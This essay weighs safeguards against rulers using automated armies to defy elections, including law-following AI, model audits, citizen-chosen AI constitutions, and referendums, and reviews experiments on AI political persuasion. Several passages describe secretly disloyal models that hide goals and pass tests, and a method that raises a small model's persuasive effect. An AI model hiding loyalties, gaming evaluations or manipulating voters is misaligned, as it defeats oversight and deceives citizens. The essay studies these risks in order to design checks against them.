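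Audits are meant to establish whether a system has loyalties its developer has not disclosed. Forethought wants independent auditors to examine the inside of the model, its training data and, ideally, the training code with a full history of changes. The developer would also record a digital fingerprint of the model right after training so that others could detect later tampering.

When emergency powers have an expiry date, the ruler needs a majority in the legislature to keep them, rather than opponents needing one to end them. A legislature could attach a date to any permission to use autonomous systems at home, or to any wartime suspension of the approval rules. The date would have most effect if the systems stopped accepting orders under the permission once it lapsed. Otherwise, an automated force would keep obeying a ruler who ignored the date, just as it would obey one who ignored an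 election.

### Effects on the compliance condition

Most of these measures are attempts to raise *p*, the probability that the forces refuse to help a ruler who has lost a vote.

| Proposal | Effect on the condition | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI | Raises *p* directly | Reliable training and an accepted reading of the law |
| Several providers | Stops *p* from collapsing when one supplier is disloyal | Suppliers that do not share design tools |
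| Limits on one person's command | Raises *p* by putting human officers between the ruler and the machines | Officers willing to refuse |
| Approval by several officials | Raises *p* by adding people who can block an order | Officials whom the ruler cannot replace |
| Equal access to AI | Raises *p* and *L*, because opponents can detect a plot earlier and resist it | Comparable computing power |
| Audits | Make the ruler's own estimate of *p* more accurate | Access to the model and its training |
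| Expiry dates | Lower *G*, the value of staying in power, and make later orders plainly unlawful | Systems that treat the date as final |

None of them raises *s*, the share of output that citizens can withhold, so the task is harder than it looks. In the earlier example, the ruler of a country with an automated economy yields only if the probability of refusal is at least 0.45, whereas 0.1 is enough with a human economy.

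The human army in that example had a 0.3 probability of refusing. If AI were no more likely to refuse, the ruler could still defy the vote, so law-following AI would have to be better at refusing than the soldiers it replaced. O'Keefe and colleagues think AI agents could be more law-abiding than many people, because developers can choose an agent's dispositions and governments can decline to deploy agents that lack the right ones.

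### Citizens who choose the rules

AI companies already write "constitutions," documents that describe how a model should behave, and train their models to follow them. The Civitas Institute observes that a few employees write these documents in private. A legislature could write them instead, but many Americans doubt that Congress is capable of it.

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 citizens, chosen by lot to represent the country, who would serve for two years. After three months of training, they would select three constitutions from candidates submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered at least 100,000 electronic signatures. A company that wanted the federal contracts covered by the scheme would have to train its models on one of the three. The selections would last two years,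 after which a new council could keep, amend or replace them.

Companies could decline and lose the business. Frazier expects few to do so, and thinks large private customers would come to prefer models that met the same standard. McMullan and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that the First Amendment's protection of free speech is an obstacle to government regulation of what these documents contain. Working through contracts may avoid this obstacle, because a condition that a company can refuse is probably easier to defend than a direct command.

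The council could make refusal of unlawful orders a condition of government business, but the proposal does not require it to. The proposal also gives a good deal of influence to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency. The agency would help prepare the training, assess the candidates and recall the council if a constitution became outdated. It would not choose the winners, but it belongs to the executive branch, and a president who controlled it could influence what the citizens learned and when they met. Giving this work to an independent secretariat would be an obvious improvement.

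Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, pay more attention to this danger. Their panels, also drawn by lot, would decide hypothetical cases in fields such as policing or war, and agencies would favour models whose decisions and reasons most resembled the panels'. The cases would stay secret until the test so that companies could not train models for them. An appointed commission would run the process. Its members would serve staggered six-year terms and could be removed only for cause, and there would be limits on how many could come from one party.

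Frazier and Reddie acknowledge that models could score well by copying the public's mistakes. A popular leader's unlawful order may have majority support, and a model rewarded for agreeing with the public would be a poor safeguard against such a leader. Such a test could therefore supplement a duty to obey the law but could not replace it.

### When branches of government disagree

A machine can refuse unlawful orders only if there is a way to decide which orders are unlawful. In 2026 the US Justice Department issued an opinion that the Presidential Records Act, which requires presidents to preserve their official records, was unconstitutional. The Standing's *DOJ opinion declares Presidential Records Act unconstitutional* (2026) reports that a court ordered the White House to comply with the act from 26 May, but that the order did not directly bind the president or vice president. Until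 the court acted, an AI system in charge of the records would have had to choose between the statute and the opinion. It would then have had to decide whether the president could still give an instruction that White House staff could not.

Human officials also have to decide whose reading of the law to follow, and American practice favors the president's. *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch* explains that the president's interpretations of the law bind the executive branch, and that courts cannot review most of its actions. Few people think that only courts may interpret the Constitution, as Clarke and Epps (2025) note in *The Practice of Executive Constitutionalism*. An AI system that adopted the president's reading would therefore have a respectable legal basis, but it could not check the president. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could lawfully require executive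 agencies to use AI that sometimes rejected that reading.

An AI could decide what the law requires by predicting how a court would rule, but this offers little guidance on the many rules that bind the executive and never come before a judge. O'Keefe and colleagues add that such a system would have to ignore the possibility of winning a case by bribing the judge or escaping punishment through a pardon. An AI that relied on its own reading of the law might reach a radical conclusion and act on it throughout the government.

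Deferring to judges could also concentrate power. If every automated government system followed the latest ruling, a single district judge could change how all of them behave. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country. Forethought warns that a committee whose interpretations the systems always accepted could itself stage a coup. A supreme court that claimed the legislature's powers today would fail, because the army would be unlikely to support it. The systems might therefore need to predict what the committee would decide if it were acting in good faith, which is harder to define.

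These difficulties are smallest, and law-following AI should work best, when an order would be unlawful on almost any reading of the law, such as an order to arrest the opposition or seize the ballot boxes. But a careful ruler would look for a plausible legal argument before giving an order, and advanced AI would be good at finding one.

### Whether anyone can check that a system obeys

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, say that before governments entrust an agent with power, they need to verify that it will obey the law, even when someone instructs it to break the law. This requires evidence that the agent understands the law and will act on that understanding.

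Evidence that AI models understand the law has improved quickly. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that an OpenAI model earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while a later one earned several A+ grades in 2025. Exams are an imperfect guide, because test questions can leak into training data and experts often disagree about what a good legal answer is. The law of war is especially difficult because it requires commanders to weigh harm to civilians against military advantage, and there is no agreed formula for doing so. An automated weapon that is too permissive will kill civilians unlawfully, and one that is too cautious may fail to attack a lawful target and leave allied soldiers exposed.

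It is much harder to establish how a system would behave during an attempted coup. Frazier judged in June 2026 that AI constitutions were very effective at shaping behaviour. A month earlier, O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in their workshop proceedings that making AI reliably do what its operator intends was an unsolved problem. Both assessments can be right, since a model may behave well in nearly all ordinary use and still fail in a rare situation that its testers did not imagine. A secretly disloyal model would be worse, because it could recognise the tests and pass them. Forethought notes that researchers have already built models that hide their goals until they can act on them.

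Outsiders also have limited access. According to Frazier and Reddie, AI companies were too opaque in mid-2026 for the public to audit their training data or methods, and had no legal obligation to disclose how they shaped a model's character. In general, then, an outside tester in 2026 could find many kinds of bad behaviour but could not certify that a model had no hidden loyalty. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal to use federally funded research centres as assessors. These centres do not depend on AI developers for money, so they would have no stake in the results.

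Published rules may not apply to the systems that matter most. Anthropic's constitution tells its model Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* points out that the company also has specialised models that do not fully fit the constitution, and argues that those it supplies to the Defense Department are among them. A legislature would need to know which model an army was using, and under what rules, before relying on any test result.

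Nobody can certify the loyalty of human soldiers either, but thousands of soldiers are unlikely to share the same hidden defect. If a model has one, every copy of it does too. The case for using several providers is therefore strongest when a model's loyalty is hardest to verify.

### Whether those in power can remove the safeguards

A safeguard against a ruler does little if the ruler can repeal it. Forethought describes a popular president who orders AI into every part of the executive branch, with instructions to put presidential directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and journalists protest, but the courts allow the deployment. The elected institutions all still exist and human officials are still there to object, but the institutions fail because nobody with enough power stops the president.

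A ruler with a loyal majority in the legislature would not need to break the law. The majority could abolish the approval rules, extend the emergency and legalise whatever the ruler wanted the machines to do. Law-following AI would then carry out the new laws. Constitutional limits would make this harder only as long as the courts that enforce them stayed independent.

The Forethought researchers concede that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards, but they argue that several things can make removal harder. Some safeguards need another party's consent to change, such as the terms of a contract with an AI company. That protection is weaker if the government can punish the company or switch to another supplier, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests. Other safeguards would have powerful defenders, because legislators and rival companies would lose information or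 influence without them. A safeguard that barely reduces speed or convenience is also harder to remove, because a leader has no innocent reason for doing so.

Another reply is that many people would seize power only if it were easy. If a president would need two years of dismissals and broken contracts to gain control of an automated army, most presidents might never consider it. The delay would also give officials time to notice a leader dismantling the approval rules and to act while human soldiers and workers still had some leverage, which is another reason to pass the rules early.

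Forethought's most general reply is that leaders have a self-interested reason to agree now on rules that bind everyone. Few of today's politicians, generals and executives can be confident of ending up in control of the decisive systems, and the rest would be at the mercy of whoever did. A governing party that expects to lose office within a few years has a similar reason to limit what its successors can do. The incentive weakens as the likely winner becomes clearer, and a president who already commands a mostly automated army may no longer have it.

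## The view that direct popular votes are the check that is missing

A ruler with a loyal legislature can repeal the safeguards an earlier legislature passed. Supporters of direct democracy would give voters the power to block the repeal. If the limits on an automated army could change only by popular vote, a ruler would have to win over millions of people instead of a few hundred politicians. If the legislature never passed such limits, citizens could write their own and put them on the ballot. Supporters mainly want votes that citizens can force or that a constitution requires, because a ruler who calls a vote can also choose the question.

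### The cost of capture

Montana has had the citizens' initiative since 1906. Thomas (2026), in *Ballot Measure Would Add Constitutional Protections for Montana’s Ballot Initiative Process*, traces it to the time of the Copper Kings, the mine owners who dominated the state's politics. Matsusaka (2012), in *Disentangling the Direct and Indirect Effects of the Initiative Process*, quotes Woodrow Wilson's 1912 argument for the initiative. Wilson said that nobody would propose it if state legislatures really represented the people, and that private interests got their way through party machines and committee meetings.

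Part of the argument is that a referendum is harder to corrupt than a legislature. Suppose a company is 20 votes short in a chamber of 400. It can fund, bribe or threaten 20 legislators, and because they vote in public, it can check that they did as it wanted. If the same question went to a referendum of 10 million voters, with 55% against the company, it would have to change more than 500,000 minds, and the secret ballot would prevent it from checking how any of them voted.

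Companies can reach all voters at once through advertising. Between 2000 and 2020, campaigns spent $4.2 billion on ballot measures in California and $1.5 billion on elections to the state legislature, according to a primer from the University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government. Critics can take this as evidence that wealthy groups have moved into direct democracy. Supporters can reply that it shows how expensive voters are to persuade, and that the figure for legislators leaves out lobbying. Another reply, which Matsusaka sets out in *Subversion of the Many by the Few*, is that wealthy groups already have disproportionate influence in the legislature, so an initiative may reduce their advantage even if they keep some of it.

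In 2022 Swiss voters rejected a law exempting certain businesses from a tax on new capital, and another exempting domestic bonds from a withholding tax, which could have cost the government around 800 million francs. Roskoshnyi (2024), in *Direct democracy and AI*, argues that votes like these make lobbying less attractive, because a company that has persuaded parliament may still lose the popular vote. Voters can thus reverse a concession to business, though parliament may have had respectable reasons for making it.

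The argument from price is weaker when the buyer has almost unlimited money. A group that owned most of an automated economy might be able to afford both the legislature and the referendum campaign. Supporters therefore have a reason to want these votes early, before wealth becomes so concentrated.

### The initiative as a threat

The right to launch an initiative can change policy even if nobody uses it. Suppose policies lie on a line from 0 to 10, where higher numbers mean the police rely more on machines. The *median voter*, who has half the electorate on either side, wants 5, so a proposal of 5 would beat any alternative in a majority vote. The legislature wants 8 and would get it if voters couldn't launch initiatives.

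Suppose a group of citizens agrees with the median voter and can put 5 on the ballot at a cost equivalent to 1 on the same line. The group would gain 3 by replacing a policy of 8 and 2 by replacing a policy of 7, so it would launch an initiative against either. At 6 the gain would only equal the cost, so the group would have no reason to launch one. The legislature can therefore go no further than 6. If an initiative costs 3, however, even a policy of 8 isn't worth challenging, and the legislature can have what it wants.

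For costs between 0 and 3, the policy equals 5 plus the cost. A legislature that dislikes initiatives doesn't need to abolish them, because each extra fee or signature requirement moves policy closer to its own preference.

No initiative would reach the ballot in this model, because the legislature knows exactly how far it can go. Real legislators have to guess, and Matsusaka notes that this uncertainty can also make them give in to an extreme group, which moves policy away from the median voter. If the legislature and the median voter both wanted 5, a wealthy group that wanted 9 might still get a 6 by threatening an initiative that legislators feared would pass.

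The model also depends on the government obeying the result. If it could ignore a vote without consequences, the threat of one would have no effect and the legislature would choose 8, however cheap initiatives were.

### Whether initiatives bring policy closer to majority opinion

Matsusaka (2010), in *Popular Control of Public Policy*, examined ten yes-or-no issues, such as whether to allow the death penalty, and compared each American state's policy with what surveys suggested its majority wanted. Policy matched majority opinion in 59% of the 500 cases, not much better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. It matched in 64% of cases in states with the initiative and 54% in states without it. After adjusting for other differences, including region, education and whether judges face re-election, Matsusaka put the gap at 18 to 19 percentage points.

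Several popular election reforms, including limits on campaign contributions and independent redistricting commissions, showed no reliable connection with majority opinion. This supports the claim that direct votes supply something that better elections do not. States where initiatives could amend the constitution also did better than states where they could only make ordinary laws (66% against 55%), but there were too few states of the second kind to be confident about the difference.

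Term limits for legislators account for a good part of the result. Only 32% of states had the policy on term limits that their voters wanted, and most of the states with limits had adopted them by initiative. Leaving this issue out made the effect smaller but did not remove it. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, who used a similar method, found no significant effect. Matsusaka suspects they found none because they adjusted for term limits, which are largely a product of initiatives.

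Matsusaka's 2012 study tried to separate the effect of passing initiatives from the effect of threatening them. Across nine issues, states with the initiative were 16 percentage points more likely to follow majority opinion than states without it. The difference was 35 points where voters had passed an initiative on the issue, but 9 where the initiative was only a threat. Some of those policies might have come about anyway. Voters in 11 states banned same-sex marriage by initiative, for example, but legislatures in 19 others put similar bans on the ballot themselves.

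The threat seems to work better in Switzerland. Leemann and Wasserfallen (2016), in *The Democratic Effect of Direct Democracy*, asked 1,507 voters and 431 politicians about the same ten policies, including smoking bans and voting rights for foreigners. They used the answers to estimate how far the government and the voters disagreed in each of the 26 cantons, then compared cantons where citizens could easily force a vote with those where it was difficult. When the government and the majority agreed, easy access raised the predicted chance of a policy the majority supported by about 17 percentage points, though this estimate was barely distinguishable from zero. When they disagreed modestly, it raised the chance by about 41 points.

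Whether a canton had voted on the policy in the previous three years made no difference. Leemann and Wasserfallen conclude that governments mostly gave way in advance. Based on the model, American legislatures might give way less often partly because initiatives may cost more to launch there. But the two countries differ in many other ways. Leemann and Wasserfallen note that well-funded interest groups hardly exist in the small cantons, and they expect direct democracy to matter less in the United States, where most issues fall along a single left-right division that elections already cover. The automation of armies and police might be an exception if it split both parties internally.

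These studies cover governments that normally accept the results of votes. They provide fairly good evidence that such governments do more of what the majority wants when citizens can force a vote. They cannot show whether a government able to defy voters would obey them, because a smoking ban doesn't threaten anyone's hold on power. Even in Switzerland, as Leemann and Wasserfallen acknowledge, politicians can depart somewhat from voters' wishes when they carry out a law.

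### Votes as a safety valve

The political scientist David Altman has studied a different effect of direct democracy. *Decompressing to prevent unrest* (2025) compares democracies around the world since 1970 and finds fewer resistance campaigns, both violent and nonviolent, in countries where citizens have more access to votes they can start themselves. Altman's explanation is that these votes serve as a safety valve by letting people act on grievances between elections. The finding holds after adjusting for economic conditions, but the data have gaps, and Altman warns that populists or extremists can take over these votes. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman adds that AI could make such votes set off unrest instead of preventing it.

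Fewer resistance campaigns could mean governments have dealt with people's complaints, or only that people have become less willing to protest. The difference matters if Acemoglu and Robinson are right that the vote depends on rulers' fear of revolution. If initiatives make people less likely to rebel, they might also weaken one reason governments respect the results. A ruler with an automated army might even be glad to let people vote on minor matters.

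### Decisions that could go to a vote

Direct democracy could affect coercive power most clearly by setting rules for automated systems before anyone can use those systems to ignore a vote. The broadest question, which Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal raise in *AGI and Democracy*, is whether democracies should allow companies to pursue artificial general intelligence at all. Voters could answer it directly, but a single yes-or-no vote would settle very little about who may control the systems that companies build. Supporters of direct votes could also propose narrower ones.

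An initiative could ban the use of autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens, a rule Forethought has tentatively suggested. The initiative would need to define these weapons precisely enough that officials could not get around the ban by renaming the equipment. An optional referendum could let citizens block a law that replaced soldiers with machines.

Voters could require large AI companies to place some of their shares in a public fund that paid dividends to every citizen. If they did this by constitutional initiative, the fund would be harder to cancel than ordinary government payments, because the legislature could not cancel it without another popular vote. The fund would still rely on courts and officials to make the companies pay, and citizens would have a say in how the companies used their systems only if the shares carried votes.

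Requiring a popular vote on each extension of a state of emergency would stop a legislative majority loyal to the government from prolonging it on its own. Switzerland has a version of this rule, and Roskoshnyi notes that citizens there can demand a referendum on an emergency law if it lasts more than a year. This leaves the government free to act quickly, but a year may be far too long if an automated force can arrest the opposition in that time.

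Legislators have a personal interest in how long they can serve, and Matsusaka's figures suggest that they often disregard the public on term limits. A constitution could require a popular vote to extend a president's term. However, presidents have won such votes, and critics of referendums emphasize this.

Citizens have begun to vote directly on technology, the Swiss on digital identity and Americans on data centres. In December 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a proposed California initiative as a new arena for AI policy, because it appealed directly to voters while the federal executive was preparing legal challenges to states' actions on AI.

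### When legislatures raise the cost

An obvious objection is that legislatures write many of the rules for initiatives. They can make an initiative more expensive to launch or harder to pass, and can sometimes undo one that passes. In Florida, where constitutional amendments need 60% approval, a 2024 measure to protect abortion rights failed with 57% (Michigan Public, 2026). A study by the Initiative and Referendum Institute found that legislatures proposed an average of 2.3 constitutional amendments restricting direct democracy per two-year election cycle between 1955 and 2024, with four restrictive amendments for each one that expanded it.

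Missouri's legislature tried several of these methods. In 2024 almost 58% of voters approved a law requiring employers to provide paid sick leave, and legislators repealed it the next year. They could because Missouri was one of 11 states with no limits on changing laws that voters had passed, according to Ballotpedia, a website that tracks elections. Legislators could not change a constitutional amendment without another popular vote, so they proposed making amendments harder to pass.

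Their proposal, Amendment 4, would have required citizens' constitutional amendments to win a majority in each of the state's eight congressional districts. KBIA's *Missouri voters reject Amendment 4* (2026) notes that amendments proposed by the legislature would still have needed only a simple statewide majority. Opponents said that an initiative could fail with as much as 95% support. If turnout were equal in every district, the maximum would be just under 94%, because half the voters in one district, a sixteenth of the state's total, could block an initiative. In August 2026, 80.3% of voters rejected the amendment, according to a near-final count reported by Common Dreams.

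Campaigners had meanwhile used an initiative to propose Amendment 6, which passed in November by about 60% to 40%. Legislators now need 80% of each chamber to propose changing or repealing anything voters have passed by initiative since 2010, and voters must then approve the change. The amendment also makes the initiative a fundamental right and stops the legislature from weakening it. In the model, this keeps legislators from raising the cost of an initiative and makes it much harder for them to take back what voters have won.

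Montana's legislature had used smaller obstacles, including a $3,700 filing fee, which the state supreme court struck down. Initiative 133, a constitutional amendment, passed in November with about 65% of the vote in early returns. Its main rule, quoted in *Measure to protect citizen initiatives on Montana's ballot* (Szpaller, 2026), bars the government from burdening the right of initiative unless it has a compelling interest and uses the least restrictive means. Courts call this test *strict scrutiny*, and few restrictions survive it. The legislator behind several of Montana's restrictions said they were meant to make the process more transparent. The state's chamber of commerce called the amendment vague and unnecessary.

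Voters do sometimes agree to restrict direct democracy. Edwards reports in *Voters approve two measures to expand the initiative and referendum process* that they approved 17 of the 39 restrictions put to them between 2000 and August 2026. In November 2026 they rejected four more, in Idaho, North Dakota, South Dakota and Utah, while a fifth, in California, was too close to call the next day.

The protections also have drawbacks. An 80% threshold makes a badly written law hard to correct, which could be a serious problem for rules about a technology that changes every few months. A former Republican Party chair in Missouri warned that Amendment 6 could attract wealthy groups from outside the state. The campaign for Montana's measure had raised $2.44 million, mostly from national groups.

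Missouri's legislature has not given up either. Voters rejected a new abortion ban on the same day they passed Amendment 6, and a Republican legislator who had helped put the ban on the ballot said he would turn to new regulations. KCUR's *Missourians rejected another abortion ban. Republicans say they’re not giving up yet* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Incrementalism is key." Opponents are also likely to challenge Amendment 6 in court, particularly the part that protects measures passed since 2010.

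Amendment 6 nearly missed the ballot. According to ProPublica's *Missouri Voters Just Made It Much Harder for Lawmakers*, Missouri's secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, refused to certify it and rejected a petition for a referendum on a new map of congressional districts. The state supreme court ordered both onto the ballot. When Hoskins tried to use the new map anyway, the court found him in contempt. He backed down before the justices had to decide whether to have him arrested. An arrest would have required officers willing to carry it out.

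## The view that popular votes are the wrong check

Supporters of direct democracy want initiatives to be cheap to organize, because a legislature can ignore the public when initiatives are expensive. David Altman, whose research links citizen-led votes to fewer resistance campaigns, worries that AI will make initiatives too cheap. Other critics would object to popular votes even without AI. Some put more trust in courts and competition, some doubt that voters judge policy well, and some think voting has never constrained the owners of wealth much.

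### How AI could change initiatives

In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman imagines a European country in 2029 where a group with hidden funding uses AI to find out what worries voters, draft an initiative for the mass deportation of undocumented migrants and organise signature collection. Fake supporters argue for the initiative in flawless local dialect on thousands of online forums, and it passes with 58% of the vote. Although citizens both proposed and approved the law, it leads to a constitutional crisis and violent protests.

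In this scenario, AI removes an obstacle at each of three stages. Drafting a proposal used to require lawyers, because a badly written one would not survive in court. Altman expects a language model to write a sound one in seconds for anyone with a subscription. Collecting signatures used to take a large organisation. AI could identify the people most open to persuasion, send volunteers to their streets at the right time of day, and create thousands of fake online supporters whose enthusiasm attracts real ones. During the campaign, each voter could get a different message. A retiree might see a video about immigration and pensions while a young environmentalist sees one about overpopulation, and the two would never take part in the same debate.

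Altman thinks well-funded groups would gain most, because unions and community associations make decisions in meetings and could not keep up. He also expects the losing side to doubt any result an AI campaign helped produce.

Cheaper drafting and signature collection are not obviously bad. In the earlier model, where the median voter wanted 5 and policy settled at 5 plus the cost of an initiative, cutting that cost from 2 to 0.5 would move policy from 7 to 5.5. Groups that cannot afford lawyers would also benefit. AI can probably help collect signatures. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 participants, in which AI had sizeable effects on whether people signed real petitions. AI's effects on opinions in these experiments did not correlate with its effects on actions, so a campaign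 that is good at changing minds may be no better at collecting signatures.

Signatures only put a question on the ballot, and voters can still reject it. Most of Altman's case therefore depends on whether AI can change how people vote.

### Experiments on AI persuasion

Early results suggested that chatbots were about as persuasive as ordinary campaigning. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had some participants watch a video of a teacher arguing that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents, while others discussed the question with a chatbot. Each treatment raised support by about 13 percentage points.

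Newer models did better. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots from four companies with a campaign advertisement on the same immigration policy. The chatbots raised the share of people supporting the policy by about 7 points more than the advertisement did. On the minimum wage, they moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement from an earlier study.

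The largest experiments took place in Britain. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation of about 14 minutes, without knowing whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and been paid to research them for about eight hours. AI still beat the debaters by 4.6 points.

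| Experiment | What AI competed with | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | A three-minute video | About 13 points each | More than half remained after five weeks, for both |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | A 200-word message by the same model | Conversation 41% more effective | 36–42% remained after a month |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | An immigration advertisement | 20.3 points against 13.5 | Not measured |
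| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Human persuaders of all kinds | 12.9 points against 7.3 | 1.9 points against 0.4 after 5–10 months |

The points in the table measure different things. The American experiments counted how many people supported a policy, while the British ones measured how far the average rating moved. Someone whose rating rises from 20 to 33 has changed their opinion but would probably still vote no.

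The experiments contradict one part of Altman's story, his expectation that messages tailored to each voter will be vastly more effective than broadcast ones. In the 2025 British experiments, giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. The amount of information the AI presented mattered more. In the contest with the debaters, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

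The participants had all agreed to take part in a study, and ordinary voters may not spend 14 minutes with a campaign's chatbot. Nyhan and colleagues, in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), expect most people to keep consuming little political news and think durable, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve.

### A referendum in which both sides have AI

Each conversation in these experiments argued for one side, whereas a referendum has two. Suppose the effects of the two campaigns simply add up. If the Yes campaign talks to a share *r*₁ of voters and raises support among them by *e*₁ points, and the No campaign talks to a share *r*₂ and lowers support by *e*₂ points, the Yes vote changes by

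*r*₁*e*₁ − *r*₂*e*₂.

If both sides' systems are equally persuasive and reach equally many voters, their effects cancel out. If each conversation shifts support by 13 points but Yes reaches 30% of voters and No reaches 20%, Yes gains 1.3 points. If both reach 30% but No's system shifts support by only 9 points, Yes gains 1.2. A 4-point difference between systems is realistic, since Chen and colleagues found roughly that gap between the most and least persuasive chatbots. Advantages of this size would decide a close referendum but not a lopsided one.

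The effects would probably be smaller in a real campaign, because each side would attack the other's chatbot. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe, 2026), 2,144 people talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%.

These figures also bear on the claim that voters are expensive to buy. The company in the earlier example had to change more than 500,000 minds. If its chatbot had effects like those in the 2026 American experiments, about 2.5 to 3.7 million people would have to talk to it shortly before the vote. Chen and colleagues estimated from simulations that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48–74, including getting people's attention, compared with $100 by ordinary campaigning. At those prices the company would pay $24–37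 million instead of $50 million. Persuading that many voters would still be far more work than influencing 20 legislators, and the researchers thought ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand.

Equal access would not remove the influence of the companies that supply the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a supplier could favor one side by deciding which positions its models will argue for. In the first of the 2026 American experiments, the chatbots accepted every assignment. A supplier might be more restrictive in a referendum on limiting its own power, which is the kind that supporters of direct democracy most want.

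Campaigns could avoid this by running their own models. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small, freely available model and added a second system that chose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model of the time. A campaign that a supplier refuses to serve could use this method, but so could anyone who wants to run the sort of campaign Altman describes.

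### Altman's remedies

Altman would keep initiatives but proposes that the law require a label on all political content made by AI, so that voters need not work out what is genuine. He concedes that newer models can erase the digital watermarks that labels depend on. Even reliable labels might change few votes. Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot was about as persuasive when it identified itself as an AI as when it claimed to be human.

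A compulsory cooling-off period between an initiative qualifying for the ballot and the vote would leave time for moderated debate. Altman contrasts this with Qatar's 2024 constitutional referendum and Hungary's 2025 government-run consultation, which both took only weeks. Evidence that persuasion fades gives the idea some support, but a campaign could save most of its conversations for the final week. The delay would mainly help opponents who need time to organise.

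Altman would also make it a serious electoral offence to fund or run large numbers of fake supporters. Prosecutors would have to identify the people responsible, who might be in another country, and courts would probably reach a verdict long after the vote. Legislation is slow too. Chile took until 2022 to add phishing to its 1993 cybercrime law, and the law still barely covers manipulation by AI.

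The last group of remedies would help people respond. Publicly funded tools could check claims and summarise the arguments for and against each measure, and independent bodies could audit the AI that campaigns use. Altman also warns that AI summaries can make voters feel informed when they have missed the trade-offs, and the tools he proposes could have the same effect. But these tools would at least give poor campaigns some of what rich ones can buy. Most of the other remedies need an impartial regulator, and a government concentrating power would have good reason to take control of it.

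Defenders of direct votes can reply that AI threatens representatives as well. A legislator who sees thousands of apparently angry constituents online may give way without a popular vote, and a lobbyist using a chatbot has far fewer people to convince in a parliament than in an electorate. Legislators have staff, hearings and more time than voters to study a bill, which may make them harder to mislead, but none of these experiments tested legislators.

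### Courts, rights and competition

In a television interview in late 2026, Anderson Cooper told Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that nobody had voted for the enormous changes AI was bringing. Amodei agreed and said he was deeply uncomfortable that a few people were making the decisions. An opinion article in Townhall, a conservative American publication, argued in response that putting those changes to a vote would be a mistake.

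According to this view, politics and business need different protections against tyranny. The American founders distrusted direct majority rule, so they filtered it through representatives and made sweeping measures hard to pass. In business, competition provides this protection, because customers punish companies that take bad risks and reward those that make useful things. Votes on each new technology would stop progress, since people fear change and cannot imagine what does not yet exist.

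A more liberal version of the objection concerns minorities. *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, by Masley, contrasts a pluralist democracy, where people with very different values can live together, with a homogenising one, where the majority imposes its values on everyone. In a town that is 80% Catholic, a rule that residents must vote on every new building would probably stop the Muslim minority from building a mosque. Masley sees a similar impulse in campaigns against data centres. Opponents often say that nobody wants the centres, although about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots every day.

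This is a strong argument against voting on everything, but it leaves room for votes on coercive power. Townhall says that democracy belongs in deciding who holds power and how far that power reaches. Whether a president may use armed robots against citizens is a decision of that kind. Masley goes further and accepts that AI could end the economic interdependence that gives powerful people a reason to respect voters, and that the public may then demand interventions he would not normally support.

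Competition is a weak restraint on anyone who controls the means of force. Citizens cannot switch to another army the way dissatisfied customers can switch to another chatbot. When a government buys autonomous weapons, suppliers compete to give it what it wants. If it wants weapons that never refuse an order, competition will produce them sooner. The owner of such weapons could also seize what a competitor had built.

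Divided powers are a better answer, and some popular votes are compatible with them. An optional referendum lets citizens block a law but not write one, so it works like an extra chamber with a veto. It could stop a legislature from giving the president an automated police force, and could not by itself take away a minority's rights. A citizens' initiative carries more of the danger Masley describes, especially where it can amend the constitution, because judges may then have no higher law to protect the minority with. A constitution could bar initiatives from changing certain rights, although someone would have to decide which ones.

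### Whether voters judge policy well

The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that most people pay little attention to policy, that many take their opinions from the party or social group they identify with, and that voters punish governments for events no government controls, such as droughts. If Achen and Bartels are right, Matsusaka's evidence that initiatives bring policy closer to majority opinion is weak support for initiatives, because the majority may be wrong about what would benefit it.

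A classic defence of majority voting, dating from the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century, is that a group can be right more often than its members. If 10,001 people vote independently and each has a 51% chance of choosing the better option, the majority will choose it about 98% of the time. But if each person's chance is 49%, the majority will choose it only about 2% of the time. A small error that most voters share can therefore remove the advantage of a large vote, and a persuasive campaign can spread such an error.

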